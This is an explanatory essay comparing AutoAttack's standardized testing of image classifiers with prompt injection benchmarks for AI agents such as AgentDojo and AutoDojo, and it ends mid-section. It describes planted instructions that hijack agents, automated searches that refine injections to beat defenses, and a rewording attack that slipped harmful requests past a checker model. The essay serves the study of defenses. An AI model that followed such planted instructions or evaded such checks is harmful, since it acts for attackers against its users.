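# Can a Fixed Attack Ensemble Standardize Prompt Injection Testing for AI Agents, as AutoAttack Did for Image Classifiers?

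## Robustness testing, prompt injection and three meanings of a fixed attack

Robustness testing means attacking a machine-learning system to measure how often the attacks make it fail. Ordinary testing reports average performance on typical inputs, which can hide rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, which a million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing. An attacker searches for inputs that cause failure, so a robustness test must do the same.

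Researchers developed the practice on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. They have since applied it to language models and, more recently, to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as email, files, payments or a browser.

### Altered images

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre et al., 2023) traces attacks on image classifiers to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changes too small to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example.

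Testing whether a classifier withstands changes "too small to notice" requires a numerical limit on their size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, includes such a limit in its definition of an adversarial example. Let x be a picture that the classifier correctly labels c, let d be a measure of distance between pictures, and let ε be the limit. An adversarial example is any picture z with d(x, z) ≤ ε that the classifier labels as something other than c. A common choice for d is the largest change to any single colour value in the picture, so ε is the most that each value may change. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, most of the paper's tests use ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255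 scale that computers use to store it.

Real attackers do not keep to such a limit, as Carlini and colleagues concede, but it makes the test well defined. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly when each has been attacked within the limit. A well-known 2018 classifier by Madry and co-workers correctly labels 87.14% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures and 44.04% after AutoAttack.

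### Planted instructions

Agents have a different weakness. A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no formal marker separating instructions from data.

Suppose a user asks an agent with access to a company's chat system to summarize an article that Bob posted in the general channel and send the summary to Alice. The agent finds the link in the channel and reads the page. But the page's owner has added a sentence asking agents to send Alice a link to a site the owner chose. If the agent treats that sentence as part of its task, Alice gets both the summary and the link, which her colleague appears to have recommended.

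In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Greshake and co-workers with introducing the idea in 2023, after earlier work on direct injection, where the person typing to the model is the attacker.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. In the example, the attacker succeeds if Alice receives the link, regardless of the summary's quality. An ASR is hard to interpret without the attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker has per case. If an injection works 5% of the time and tries are independent, it will work at least once in twenty tries about 64% of the time. The same defense could therefore be accurately reported as having an ASR of 5% with one try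 or about 64% with twenty.

### AgentDojo

The example comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used in most of the later experiments. It has four simulated workplaces, called task suites: Workspace (email, calendar and files), Slack (chat and web pages), Travel and Banking. Each suite has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each of the 97 user tasks with every injection task in the same suite, from a total of 27, gives 629 test cases. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the money or message was sent. The designers avoided using a second language model as judge because a good injection might fool the judge too.

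AgentDojo's built-in attack, called "important instructions" in the software and "Important message" in the paper, is a short text telling the agent that it must do the attacker's task before the user's. With one attempt per case, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o, then the most capable model on the ordinary tasks that the team could test in full. The rate was 92% in the Slack suite, where attackers control much of what the agent reads. It was zero for a Travel goal that required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details.

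AgentDojo results from different papers may not be comparable even when they use the same attack text, because the tasks and the code that runs the agent can differ. A US government copy, catalogued as *agentdojo inspect*, added Workspace goals involving mass data theft, which the main version has since adopted. Workspace now has 14 injection tasks, up from 6, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the benchmark's total at over 900 pairs. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version in a UK government library of evaluations, lists an ASR of 31.4% for a GPT-4o release, while the benchmark's own leaderboard lists 47.69% for the same release and attack. The model's success on ordinary tasks is nearly the same in both (68.8% and 69.07%). The two versions run the agent with different code and may use different editions of the tasks, and either could explain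 the gap in ASR.

### What a failed attack proves

True robust accuracy is the share of pictures for which no permitted change fools the classifier. A test tries only some of the permitted changes. For a set of attacks A and n test pictures, the measured figure is

R(A) = (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ∈A 1[the classifier still labels a(xᵢ) correctly],

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement holds and 0 if not. The minimum means that a picture counts as broken if any one attack breaks it. Adding an attack to A can lower R(A) or leave it alone, but it can never raise it. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one. Each broken picture is proof of a weakness, while an unbroken picture may be safe or may only have met a poor search.

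Measured robustness can depend heavily on which attack is used. Croce and Hein found that one published CIFAR-10 defense kept 89.48% robust accuracy against the first of AutoAttack's four searches, while another of the four reduced it to zero. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a new search method that put one classifier's robust accuracy more than 22 percentage points below the result of a heavy run of the standard attack.

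Attacks give an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, and only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. For one classifier of handwritten digits, a proof shows that robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Such cases are unusual. Carlini and colleagues note that proofs are often computationally infeasible even for modestly sized networks, and that they cover only the particular images checked. Most claims of robustness rest on attacks that failed, so their reliability depends on how strong those attacks were.

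For agents the direction is reversed. ASR counts the attacker's successes, so a measured ASR is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried four injection texts on each case and counted the case as broken if any of them worked, the ASR rose by about 10 points over their best single text. A low ASR can also have a cause unrelated to security. In their tests, less capable models were often harder to attack, probably because an agent that falls for an injection may still be unable to carry it out.

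### Three things called a fixed attack

Fixing the attack so that everyone runs the same test can mean at least two things, and critics usually have a third kind of attack in mind as the alternative.

A static attack set is a collection of attack texts written once and replayed unchanged against every defense. AgentDojo's built-in attack is one example, a fixed text with slots for the attacker's goal and for the names of the user and the model. Addressing GPT-4o as "Claude" in the model slot cut the ASR from 45.8% to 23.7%. The image equivalent is a set of pictures altered once, against one classifier, and then shown to all the others. Carlini and colleagues recommend replaying pictures this way as one check among many, and they expect it to succeed less often than an attack computed on the target itself.

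A fixed attack procedure runs one search algorithm with the same settings on every defense, but the attacks it produces differ from target to target. AutoAttack is an example. Croce and Hein froze the number of steps, the rule for shrinking the steps and the other settings, with an adjusted version for classifiers that behave randomly. They call the result "parameter-free", meaning that the person running the test has nothing to tune. The search uses the responses of the classifier under test to compute the altered photographs, so two classifiers tested on the same originals face different altered versions.

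The counterpart of AutoAttack for agents would therefore be a frozen search method, not a list of injection strings. Ma and colleagues have built something close to one. In AutoDojo, a language model writes an injection, and the software plants it and runs the defended agent on several user requests that lead it to the planted text. The model receives only the number of runs the injection hijacked. It then reviews the ranking of earlier attempts, proposes reasons why some did better, and writes another. After a small, preset number of rounds, AutoDojo returns the best injection. The model is never told which defense is in place, but its injections adapt to that defense, and some got past a filter that had stopped every static injection. Making this a standard would require fixing the model that writes the injections, its instructions, the starting texts and the number of rounds. Ma and colleagues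 designed AutoDojo to take in new attacks as they appear, which is sensible for a research tool but conflicts with freezing it.

A defense-specific attack is one whose goal, method or settings somebody changed using knowledge of the defense it targets. One defense in AgentDojo repeats the user's request after every tool call, so that the real task is the last thing the model reads. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that it would survive an attacker who knows about the repetition and tells the model in advance to disregard whatever comes next. Schwinn and colleagues carried out a defense-specific attack, though on a chatbot rather than an agent. The defense had a second model check every fragment of a prompt for harmful requests. They replaced the suspicious words with bland ones, so the checker had nothing to flag, and then ran a standard search algorithm to recover the harmful answer. They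 reworded the request because they knew how the defense worked, and a fixed procedure would have had no basis for that change.

Researchers call both of the last two kinds "adaptive", which blurs the difference between them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reserve the word for attacks "specifically designed to target a given defense". By that standard AutoDojo is not adaptive, since its attacker has the same general knowledge whatever the defense. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe it as adaptive throughout, meaning that the injections change in response to the target. *AutoPI* (2026) likewise presents a method for turning a benchmark's fixed injection templates into an "adaptive attack" by having a language model explore variations. AgentDojo uses the word even more loosely, for an attack that picks the best of four prewritten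 texts for each case and is therefore an ensemble of static attacks.

The wording matters because people draw conclusions from it. A developer who writes that a defense withstood adaptive attacks may have run a generic search overnight, or may have spent weeks looking for the defense's weak point. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar problem in papers on image defenses, which often reused an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defense without changing it to suit the new one.

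### The question and two objections

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack because readers could not tell good defenses from bad ones. Each paper had tested its defense in its own way, and even papers that tried to follow published guidelines often got the evaluation wrong. They meant AutoAttack to be "the minimal test for any new defense", one that anyone could run without special skill, rather than the strongest possible attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then made it the standard test for a public ranking that came to include more than 120 models. Agent developers now have much the same difficulty. Could a fixed set of injection searches, run the same way on every agent, give them comparable numbers and a shared minimum of rigor?

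One objection is that defenses can overfit to a known test, intentionally or not, and score well on it without resisting other attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn against using the same attack for training and testing, even if it is the strongest one known, because training tunes the defense against that attack. The RobustBench team invited outside evaluations with defense-specific attacks because of this risk. Schwinn and colleagues argue that simple shared benchmarks make results easier to compare and reduce errors, but that narrow ones are prone to overfitting.

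The other objection would hold even if every developer tested in good faith. The strongest attacks may be those tailored to a particular defense, and a fixed procedure excludes such tailoring by design. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published image defenses and reported that no single strategy would have been enough for all of them. They concluded that adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for a specific defense, "cannot be automated".

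Debenedetti and colleagues gave two reasons for not making AgentDojo a static benchmark. First, the injection attacks of 2024 were generic texts, whereas image researchers at least had attacks such as AutoAttack that optimize against the defense being tested. A good enough search method would solve this problem. Second, it is very easy to build a weak defense that stops any one particular attack, and better search would not change that. How much this counts against a fixed ensemble depends on its purpose, because a test too weak to certify a defense can still expose many bad ones.

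## How AutoAttack works and what it standardized

By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defense for image classifiers tested it with a single attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), or with a weaker relative of it. A classifier computes a score for every class and answers with the highest-scoring one. To run PGD, the attacker picks a loss function, a number that rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. The gradient of the loss shows, for every colour value in the picture, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. PGD moves every value one step in the harmful direction, pulls the picture back inside the permitted limit ε, and repeats. One round is

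x(k+1) = P[ x(k) + η · sign ∇L(x(k)) ],

where x(k) is the picture after k rounds, L is the loss, η is the step size and P is the operation that pulls the picture back inside the limit.

The evaluator has to choose η, L and the number of rounds, and a poor choice makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein blamed bad evaluations on badly tuned settings, the loss function nearly everyone used, and reliance on one kind of attack. Their ensemble combines two versions of a self-adjusting PGD, with different loss functions, and two older attacks that search in other ways.

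### Auto-PGD and the step size

PGD repeatedly overshoots adversarial images if its step size η is too large, and barely leaves its starting point if η is too small. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 rounds at each of seven step sizes on four well-known classifiers. The loss usually stopped improving after a few rounds, so a large number of rounds was weak evidence that an attack was strong. In a wider comparison, the best step size differed between classifiers, so a researcher who tried only one or two could unknowingly report inflated robustness.

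Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to carry a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other. It then reviews its progress at preset checkpoints. In a run of 100 rounds, the paper's formula puts these at rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a checkpoint Auto-PGD halves the step in either of two situations:

- Fewer than 75% of the rounds since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
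- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best image found so far. It explores during the long first stretch and refines what it has found during the shorter later ones. The only remaining setting is the number of iterations, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 classifiers, giving every version the same budget. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum, a term that carries part of the last move into the next. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six, which a researcher could identify only by running them all, on 32 to 37 of the 43 classifiers, depending on the loss function. The average gain was modest. With the loss described next, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 48.53%, against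 50.47% for the most reliable of the six. Auto-PGD's main advantage is that researchers don't have to guess the step size.

### A loss function that rescaling cannot defeat

The usual loss was cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. The classifier gets its probabilities from the raw scores by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. If z₁, z₂, … are the scores, p₁, p₂, … the probabilities and y the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

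(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, with the sum running over the wrong classes.

When the classifier is extremely confident, p_y is almost 1 and every other pᵢ is almost 0, so the whole expression is almost zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round it to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in.

A classifier that scores a picture 12 for the correct class and 9 and 2 for two others is about 95% confident, and its gradient is usable. Multiplying all its scores by 100 doesn't change its answer for any picture, so it is exactly as easy or hard to fool. But the second class's probability falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰, far below the smallest number that the standard format can hold, so the gradient rounds to zero and the attack stalls.

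This happened with a published defense, a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and co-workers. Croce and Hein found that nearly all of its gradient values were zero under the cross-entropy loss, and that dividing its scores by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. In their main test, Auto-PGD lowered the classifier's accuracy from 81.30% to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with a different loss.

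That different loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR ("logits" are the raw scores):

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3).

The maximum runs over the wrong classes, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest of all the scores. The numerator is the correct class's lead over its closest rival, so the loss is positive only when a wrong class has overtaken the correct one. In the example, DLR is −(12 − 9)/(12 − 2) = −0.3. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −300/1,000, which is still −0.3. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant to all of them changes neither, so the loss stays the same. An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator, so it goes from −3 to −300 in the same example. Across the classifiers Croce and Hein tried, the older loss was never more than 5 points better than DLR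 and was sometimes as much as 21 points worse.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR. It picks a wrong class t and pushes the picture towards that class in particular, using

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2),

and does this separately for the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10 that covers every possible mistake. On ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, it covers only the likeliest ones. Aiming at one class at a time gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted form in 35 of 36 comparisons on colour photographs, in one case by more than 12 points.

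### FAB and Square Attack

The other two attacks compensate for weaknesses that all versions of PGD share. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake, rather than any mistake within the limit. In each round it treats the boundary between two classes as flat, moves the picture onto it, and then moves the picture back towards the original. The attack succeeds if the nearest mistake it finds lies within ε. Like the DLR search, it tries nine target classes, because the full version needs a separate gradient for every class, which takes too much time and memory on ImageNet.

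Square Attack uses no gradients. It recolours a randomly placed square in the picture, keeps the change if it brings the classifier's scores closer to a mistake, and repeats with squares that shrink over time. This matters because some defenses make the gradient useless without removing the mistakes, an effect called gradient masking. For example, a defense by Xiao and co-workers made the classifier's output jump abruptly instead of changing smoothly. Against this defense, FAB did not break a single picture, so the classifier's robust accuracy stayed at 79.28%, its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Auto-PGD with DLR lowered robust accuracy to 32.34%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%.

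Croce and Hein set the same budget for every classifier:

| Attack | Information used | Runs per picture | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | 1 | 100 rounds |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Gradients | 9 | 100 rounds |
| Targeted FAB | Gradients | 9 | 100 rounds |
| Square Attack | Scores only | 1 | 5,000 queries |

Croce and Hein estimate that AutoAttack takes about as much computation in total as the original papers used on average for their own evaluations. A separate version for classifiers that behave randomly averages 20 gradients at each step to reduce noise and replaces targeted DLR with the untargeted form. It also drops FAB, whose altered images sit so close to the decision boundary that a small random shift can undo their effect.

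### Counting a picture as broken if any attack breaks it

Suppose that a classifier labels ten pictures correctly, and that the four attacks break the pictures marked ✗ in this invented example:

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | | | | | | | 70% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | | | | | 50% |
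| FAB | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | | ✗ | | | | | 60% |
| Square Attack | ✗ | | | | | | ✗ | | | | 80% |
| All four together | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | | | 30% |

The strongest single attack leaves 50% of the pictures unbroken, but FAB and Square Attack each break a picture that it missed, so the ensemble leaves 30%. Averaging the four rows would give 65%, even though a real attacker would use whichever method worked. Carlini criticized an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for reporting such averages. The order of the attacks doesn't affect the count. To save time, the software runs them one after another and passes on only the pictures that are still unbroken.

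The ensemble's real gains over its best attack are much smaller than those in the table. On one defense by Wang and Zhang, the four attacks left accuracy at 69.62%, 29.73%, 29.10% and 66.77%, and the ensemble left it at 26.93%, about 2 points below the best of them. On a classifier by Carmon and co-workers, the ensemble gained 0.01 points. The larger benefit is protection when a single attack fails, since nobody knows in advance which one will fail on a new defense. Across the classifiers in the study, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fell up to 89 points short of the best attack, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. Targeted DLR never fell more than 12 points short.

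### The first large test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, mostly from recent leading conferences. They used the original models when available and otherwise retrained them from the published code. For the 49 deterministic classifiers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for 8. The largest drop was from a reported 64.25% to zero. In the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the paper's figure, which came from an attack that needed far more computation, PGD with 180 restarts of 200 rounds each. AutoAttack also lowered the figure for all nine randomized classifiers, seven of them by more than 10 points.

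AutoAttack's corrections changed the ranking of the defenses as well as their scores. The original papers reported robust accuracies of 66.9% for the Wang and Zhang defense and 62.5% for the Carmon classifier, but AutoAttack measured 26.93% and 59.53%. The apparent leader was well behind the 2018 Madry classifier, which scored 44.04%, so the published numbers would have misled a researcher choosing which idea to build on.

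The large gaps are solid evidence that the original figures were too high. Small gaps are weaker evidence because some papers tested on only part of the test set, and with 1,000 images, for example, chance alone can move a figure near 50% by about 3 points. The sample is also incomplete because several authors did not reply or could not supply a model or code.

AutoAttack's robust accuracy figures may still be too high even when they are lower than those in the original papers, since many of those papers used weak tests. When Croce and Hein reran Square Attack on the Xiao defense with twice the queries and ten restarts, the defense's robust accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures, well below the 18.50% from the full ensemble. There is more reason to trust the figures for heavily studied classifiers. Croce and colleagues note that, of the many attacks tried on the Madry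 classifier, the best two differ by only 0.03 points.

All of these defenses also predate AutoAttack, so their developers could not have tuned them to resist it. The study therefore shows how well a fixed ensemble works when it is first released, but not whether it still works once developers have access to it.

### From an ensemble to a leaderboard

Developers who share an attack can still run it on different pictures or at different limits, or run it wrongly. RobustBench removed most of this variation. Its team fixed the limits on how much any pixel value may change (ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet) and reran the evaluation independently of each defense's authors. An entry needs a public paper and the trained model, which the authors may share privately. The team may temporarily post a self-reported score marked "unverified", but reserves the right to delete it if the model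 never arrives.

They also restricted which classifiers may enter. RobustBench excludes three kinds:

- **Classifiers whose gradients are zero.** Some defenses round off the input coarsely, so that a tiny change usually has no effect on the output and PGD has nothing to follow. An attacker can get around this by substituting a smooth approximation for the rounding step, but somebody has to design that approximation for each defense.
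- **Classifiers that behave randomly.** The same picture can get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy itself needs another definition. The usual remedy of averaging over many runs is not always enough, as Croce and colleagues note, citing Tramèr and co-workers. Most AI agents would fall foul of this rule, since language models usually choose their words partly at random.
- **Classifiers that solve an optimization problem for each picture before they answer.** Computing a gradient through such a procedure is very difficult or very expensive, and attackers generally need a loss built by hand.

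RobustBench excludes all these kinds of defense because they usually make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. AutoAttack could score them far too high, and the leaderboard would then reward whichever defense most disrupted its attacks. The RobustBench team concedes that the rules may bias the ranking and promises to relax them if somebody finds a reliable standard test for the excluded defenses.

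So the leaderboard is credible partly because of the attack and partly because it excludes classifiers on which the attack is known to be unreliable. I think people can easily overlook the exclusions when they hold up AutoAttack as a model for other fields.

### Room for outside attacks

An earlier project, RobustML, collected claims about defenses and relied entirely on outsiders to test them. According to Croce and colleagues, outsiders did not test them often enough to keep RobustML up to date. RobustBench therefore runs AutoAttack on every defense it lists and uses outside evaluations as a supplement. Its team describes AutoAttack and defense-specific attacks as complementary.

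The leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack result and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure any attack has produced. In 2021 the two differed slightly for the leading CIFAR-10 classifier, at 66.58% and 66.56%, because its developers had added another attack to the ensemble. Anyone can submit a lower figure through a form in the project's code repository.

The software also gives a warning when its result looks doubtful. An attack that can use gradients should normally do at least as well as one that cannot. If Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, the gradients are probably misleading and the true robust accuracy may be lower still. The team based this rule on the Xiao defense, whose robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead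 of one. The Xiao defense was the only entry with a warning when they published the paper. The rule catches only one kind of failure, and some entries without a warning later turned out to have scores that were much too high.

The team say they will replace AutoAttack if another parameter-free attack consistently beats it across many classifiers with a similar amount of compute.

### The leaderboard in 2026

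A late-2020 version of the RobustBench site, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed 46 classifiers for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The best had a robust accuracy of 65.87%. An ordinary, undefended classifier ranked last, labelling 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none after the attack. Three proposed defenses ranked just above it, with robust accuracy under 0.3%.

*VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust classifiers lose, counts 98 robust models in the same ranking. A 2024 classifier by Bartoldson and co-workers leads the table that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. The runner-up has 73.10% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the Bartoldson classifier first.

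The best robust accuracy on this test has risen from 44.04%, for the 2018 Madry classifier, to 73.71% over six years of publications. Self-reported figures would have hidden that progress, because the 66.9% that Wang and Zhang claimed in 2019 is higher than the best genuine result at the end of 2020.

None of the 98 models in the *VanillaBench* count dates from after 2024. Interest in the ranking may be fading, or few people may have submitted a model that would place well. AutoAttack is still in use, however. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, published in September 2026, describes it as the standard tool of the reference benchmark.

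Tests reported as AutoAttack are not always identical, though. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB, on the grounds that it posed no threat to the paper's models, and used only a quarter of the test images. The paper discloses these changes and estimates that its figures are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's, a difference nearly as large as the gap between first and second place.

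### Which of the four attacks matter

Some experimental evidence supports leaving out FAB. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis et al., 2025) switched AutoAttack's components on and off against four defended classifiers, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Three were strong models from RobustBench, and the fourth used the Xiao defense, which makes gradients misleading.

These are the results of adding the attacks one by one, with no pixel value changed by more than 8/255, for the first of the strong models and for the Xiao defense. Queries are the average number of forward and backward passes through the classifier per image.

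| Attacks used | Success rate, strong model | Queries, strong model | Success rate, Xiao defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% |
| + Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% |

On the strong model, FAB and Square Attack took more than three-quarters of the running time and fooled the model on no additional images. Results on the other two strong models were almost the same, changing by at most about 0.1 points after the second attack. On the Xiao defense, however, Square Attack raised the attack success rate by nearly 11 points. Starting from a random point and averaging gradients over several passes changed results on the strong models by around 0.1 points, and did not always help the attacker.

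Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks on ordinary robust models and keeping the full ensemble for cases where the tester suspects gradient masking. This would save a lot of computing time, but the tester would have to know which case applies, and testers have often built the defense themselves and believe in it. Square Attack also triggers RobustBench's warning, so running it only when someone already suspects a problem would prevent the warning from alerting testers who don't.

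Their sample was also narrow, as they acknowledge. The 2025 study did not include classifiers of handwritten digits, and in the original 2020 results Square Attack was the strongest or joint strongest of the four attacks on all nine of those. In the same results, FAB was the strongest single attack on five CIFAR-10 classifiers. Most of those five were weak defenses, unlike a leaderboard's top entries today, but an ensemble meant as a minimum test has to handle weak defenses more than strong ones.

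An algorithm can also choose the mixture of attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes a greedy procedure that divides a query budget among a pool of attacks and stops when no further change improves the ensemble. It produces a curve of robustness at every perturbation size, whereas AutoAttack gives a single figure at one ε. The paper adds a modified Auto-PGD to the pool because its authors consider the original among the best attacks available for this kind of perturbation limit.

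## Image defenses that held against AutoAttack and fell to other attacks

In February 2020, shortly before Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, twelve for image classifiers and one for speech recognition. The defenses' developers could not have used AutoAttack, so these were not failures of AutoAttack. Nearly all of the thirteen papers included an attack tailored to the paper's own defense, but the evaluations failed because those attacks were too weak.

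Tramèr and colleagues found out why attacks failed on each defense and designed around the cause, using existing techniques. One defense, by Hu and co-workers, runs two checks to detect altered pictures. The first adds random noise and rejects the picture if the classifier's answer shifts too much, which catches pictures that are only just inside the wrong class. The second counts the steps an attack would need to change the answer and rejects the picture if the count is high, which catches pictures pushed deep into the wrong class. Hu and co-workers had tested the defense with a loss function that added up four goals, which a search was unlikely to meet all at once. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a picture that the classifier got confidently wrong, then blended it with the original and searched for a mixture that passed both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero, and the defense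 detected none of the altered pictures.

Tramèr and colleagues argue against automating such work partly with an informal "no-free-lunch theorem": for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. AutoAttack is public and frozen, so there must be weak defenses that score well on it. The argument doesn't show how common they are, or whether researchers would build them unintentionally. The paper's October 2020 revision gives a first indication. Croce and Hein had run AutoAttack on four of the thirteen defenses, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues had broken completely.

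### A defense designed to spoil gradients

Both teams attacked the defense by Xiao and co-workers, which keeps the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept. Xiao and co-workers intended this to make the gradient unreliable.

The defense's paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and repeated Square Attack runs by Croce and colleagues, the RobustBench team, lowered it to 7.40%. The defense violated two of the ensemble's assumptions, that gradients are a useful guide and that one run of Square Attack is an adequate backup when they aren't. The RobustBench team argue, fairly, that AutoAttack did not fail completely here, since the original figure was at least 45 points too high and AutoAttack removed about 34 of them.

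Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, found that AutoAttack made a much larger error on a version of the same defense that also used adversarial training (training on attacked pictures). With a limit of 4/255, AutoAttack left its robust accuracy at 64.91%. An automated search for better attacks lowered that to 63.56% when each attack had at most a few seconds per picture, and to 17.70% when each had 30 seconds, so most of the error came from the fixed budget. The longer run took 2,280 minutes, against 157 for AutoAttack.

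### A comparison on 24 defenses

Adaptive AutoAttack is a tool that automatically searches for an attack tailored to each defense, building it from known parts instead of running the same four attacks every time. Yao and colleagues ran it and AutoAttack on 24 defended classifiers. For AutoAttack, they added smooth stand-ins for the parts of a defense that have no gradient, because all its gradient attacks would otherwise have failed on those defenses.

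On fourteen classifiers the two tools agreed to within 0.7 points, and Adaptive AutoAttack was typically about twice as fast. On the other ten it found between 3.0 and 50.8 points more adversarial examples:

| Defense | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for altered pictures | 6.17% | 3.04% |
| Transformations applied to the input | 22.30% | 12.14% |
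| Xiao defense, limit 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% |
| Xiao defense with adversarial training, limit 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| Xiao defense with adversarial training, limit 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% |
| Stutz defense | 77.64% | 26.87% |
| Image compression and a score-distorting layer, added to another classifier | 15.27% | 5.24% |
| Random rotation added to a strong classifier | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Random rotation added to a weak classifier | 22.29% | 13.45% |
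| Hu defense | 6.25% | 3.07% |

The results count less against AutoAttack than the range suggests. Three of these defenses had already scored below 7% under AutoAttack, so its results would not have led anyone to use them. The three classifiers with an added rotation or compression step appear to have been built for the experiment, not published as defenses. The two weak defenses that AutoAttack made look strong were the Xiao defense with adversarial training and the one by Stutz and co-workers.

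The Stutz defense rejects a picture when the classifier's confidence is too low. AutoAttack's assumption that any wrong label is a success for the attacker fails here, because the attack must also make the classifier confident in that label. Adaptive AutoAttack found a loss function that does this by widening the gap between the top two classes.

### Defenses that run an optimization on every picture

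RobustBench excludes classifiers that solve an optimization problem before each answer, and later results support that exclusion. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-attacked nine such defenses. Some clean up the picture before the classifier sees it, and others adjust the classifier to the picture. The reported robust accuracy was too high for all nine. It fell from 51.02% to 3.7% for the weakest defense and from 65.07% to 12.6% for another. Four of the nine made an already robust classifier easier to fool. They also made it slower, in one case by a factor of 407.

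Some of the inflated figures did not come from AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had not designed for such defenses. Kang and co-workers did use AutoAttack, and it worked as intended. They took a robust classifier and added a layer that computes its output with a numerical equation solver. They attacked the combined model with AutoAttack, and also tested it on images made by attacking the original classifier. The new layer seemed to raise robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76%.

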